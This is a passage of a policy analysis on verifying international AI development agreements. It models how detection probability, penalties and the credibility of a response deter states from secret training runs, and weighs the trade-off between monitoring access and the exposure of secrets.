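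Nuclear inspectors have a more definite target. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites an IAEA standard of about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of material. That figure is a design goal for a material that inspectors can weigh and measure, so assuming it also applies to hidden chips would be unwise.

With the other starting values unchanged, the penalty has to exceed 102 if the chance of detection is 90%, but 547 if the chance is 30%. Negotiators who do not know which estimate of detection is closer to the truth have good reason to work on *r* and *b*, which depend more on how they write the agreement.

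### When better monitoring exposes too much

Giving inspectors more access is the obvious way to raise *p*. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes letting them work alongside laboratory and data-centre staff, question employees and examine the hardware. This would probably make an unapproved run at a declared laboratory very hard to hide, but it would also put a rival's inspectors inside some of a country's most valuable companies.

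Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this kind of problem explains why arms control is rare. As Daley summarises their argument, a state needs to see enough to know that its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. The problem is worst when satellites and other national means of monitoring are not enough and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and prohibited work happen together.

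Vaynman and Volpe compare missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, fixed and distinctive, so a rival can count silos from a distance. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector checking which one may learn commercial secrets. Daley places AI clusters between the two because they are fairly easy to see but serve many purposes.

In the model, this means that even a compliant party loses something from the monitoring needed to achieve a given *p*. Suppose that the access needed for a 60% chance of detection exposes secrets worth 30 to each party, and that the agreement is worth 25 to each. Neither will sign, even though the monitoring would deter cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* counts only the resources that monitoring consumes, not the secrets it exposes, so its limit on what countries would accept is probably too generous.

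Stronger consequences can substitute for some monitoring access. With a penalty of 213 and a 50% chance of a response, the monitors need a 60% chance of detection. If the chance of a response rises to 90%, they need only 40%. This may be the best argument for settling definitions and consequences early, since parties that can rely on a response need to reveal less. The substitution is limited because a government may want to know what its rival is doing even when it believes the rival has little reason to cheat.

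Daley would also try to separate evidence of compliance from everything else an inspector might learn, and let the inspected party check what the monitors collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this other information in six narrow verification tasks. Nobody has shown that this would work across a whole agreement when the inspector is a rival government, which could combine the permitted data with its own intelligence.

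### When the prize is too large

The penalty needed to deter cheating grows with the gain, *B*, and with the starting proportions it has to be a little over twice *B*. If the heaviest penalty a violator believes it would face is the surrender of 50,000 H100s, worth $1.5 billion, that would deter cheating for gains of up to about $700 million. A company's profit from one model might fall within that limit. A government that expected a permanent military advantage would value it far more highly, and there might be no credible fine, embargo or loss of chips large enough to deter it.

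Such an advantage would also affect the other terms. If the secret run succeeds, the violator may be strong enough to prevent a response, so *r* falls just when the other parties need to respond, and *b* is close to *B*. Detection would then help only if it happened during the run and the other parties could stop the run.

The other parties may also be unwilling to respond because responding could leave them worse off than tolerating the violation. *Agreements Have a Clock* includes a case in which an all-out race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. The leading country would rather stay paused and fall behind than restart the race, so its threat to restart is not credible, and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. In this case, safety research during the pause makes the threat credible after about six months. The agreement can hold only from then until the eleventh month, when growing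 computing power makes the necessary monitoring too expensive.

The parties could instead try to reduce what a violator would gain. Rodriguez and Cox expect that under Plan A a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the declared projects, which would have far more computing power. While the declared projects continue to advance, a secret run gains its owner relatively little, so a moderate penalty may be enough to deter it. This works less well under an agreement that stops all frontier training, because a small secret project would then be catching up with rivals that were no longer advancing.
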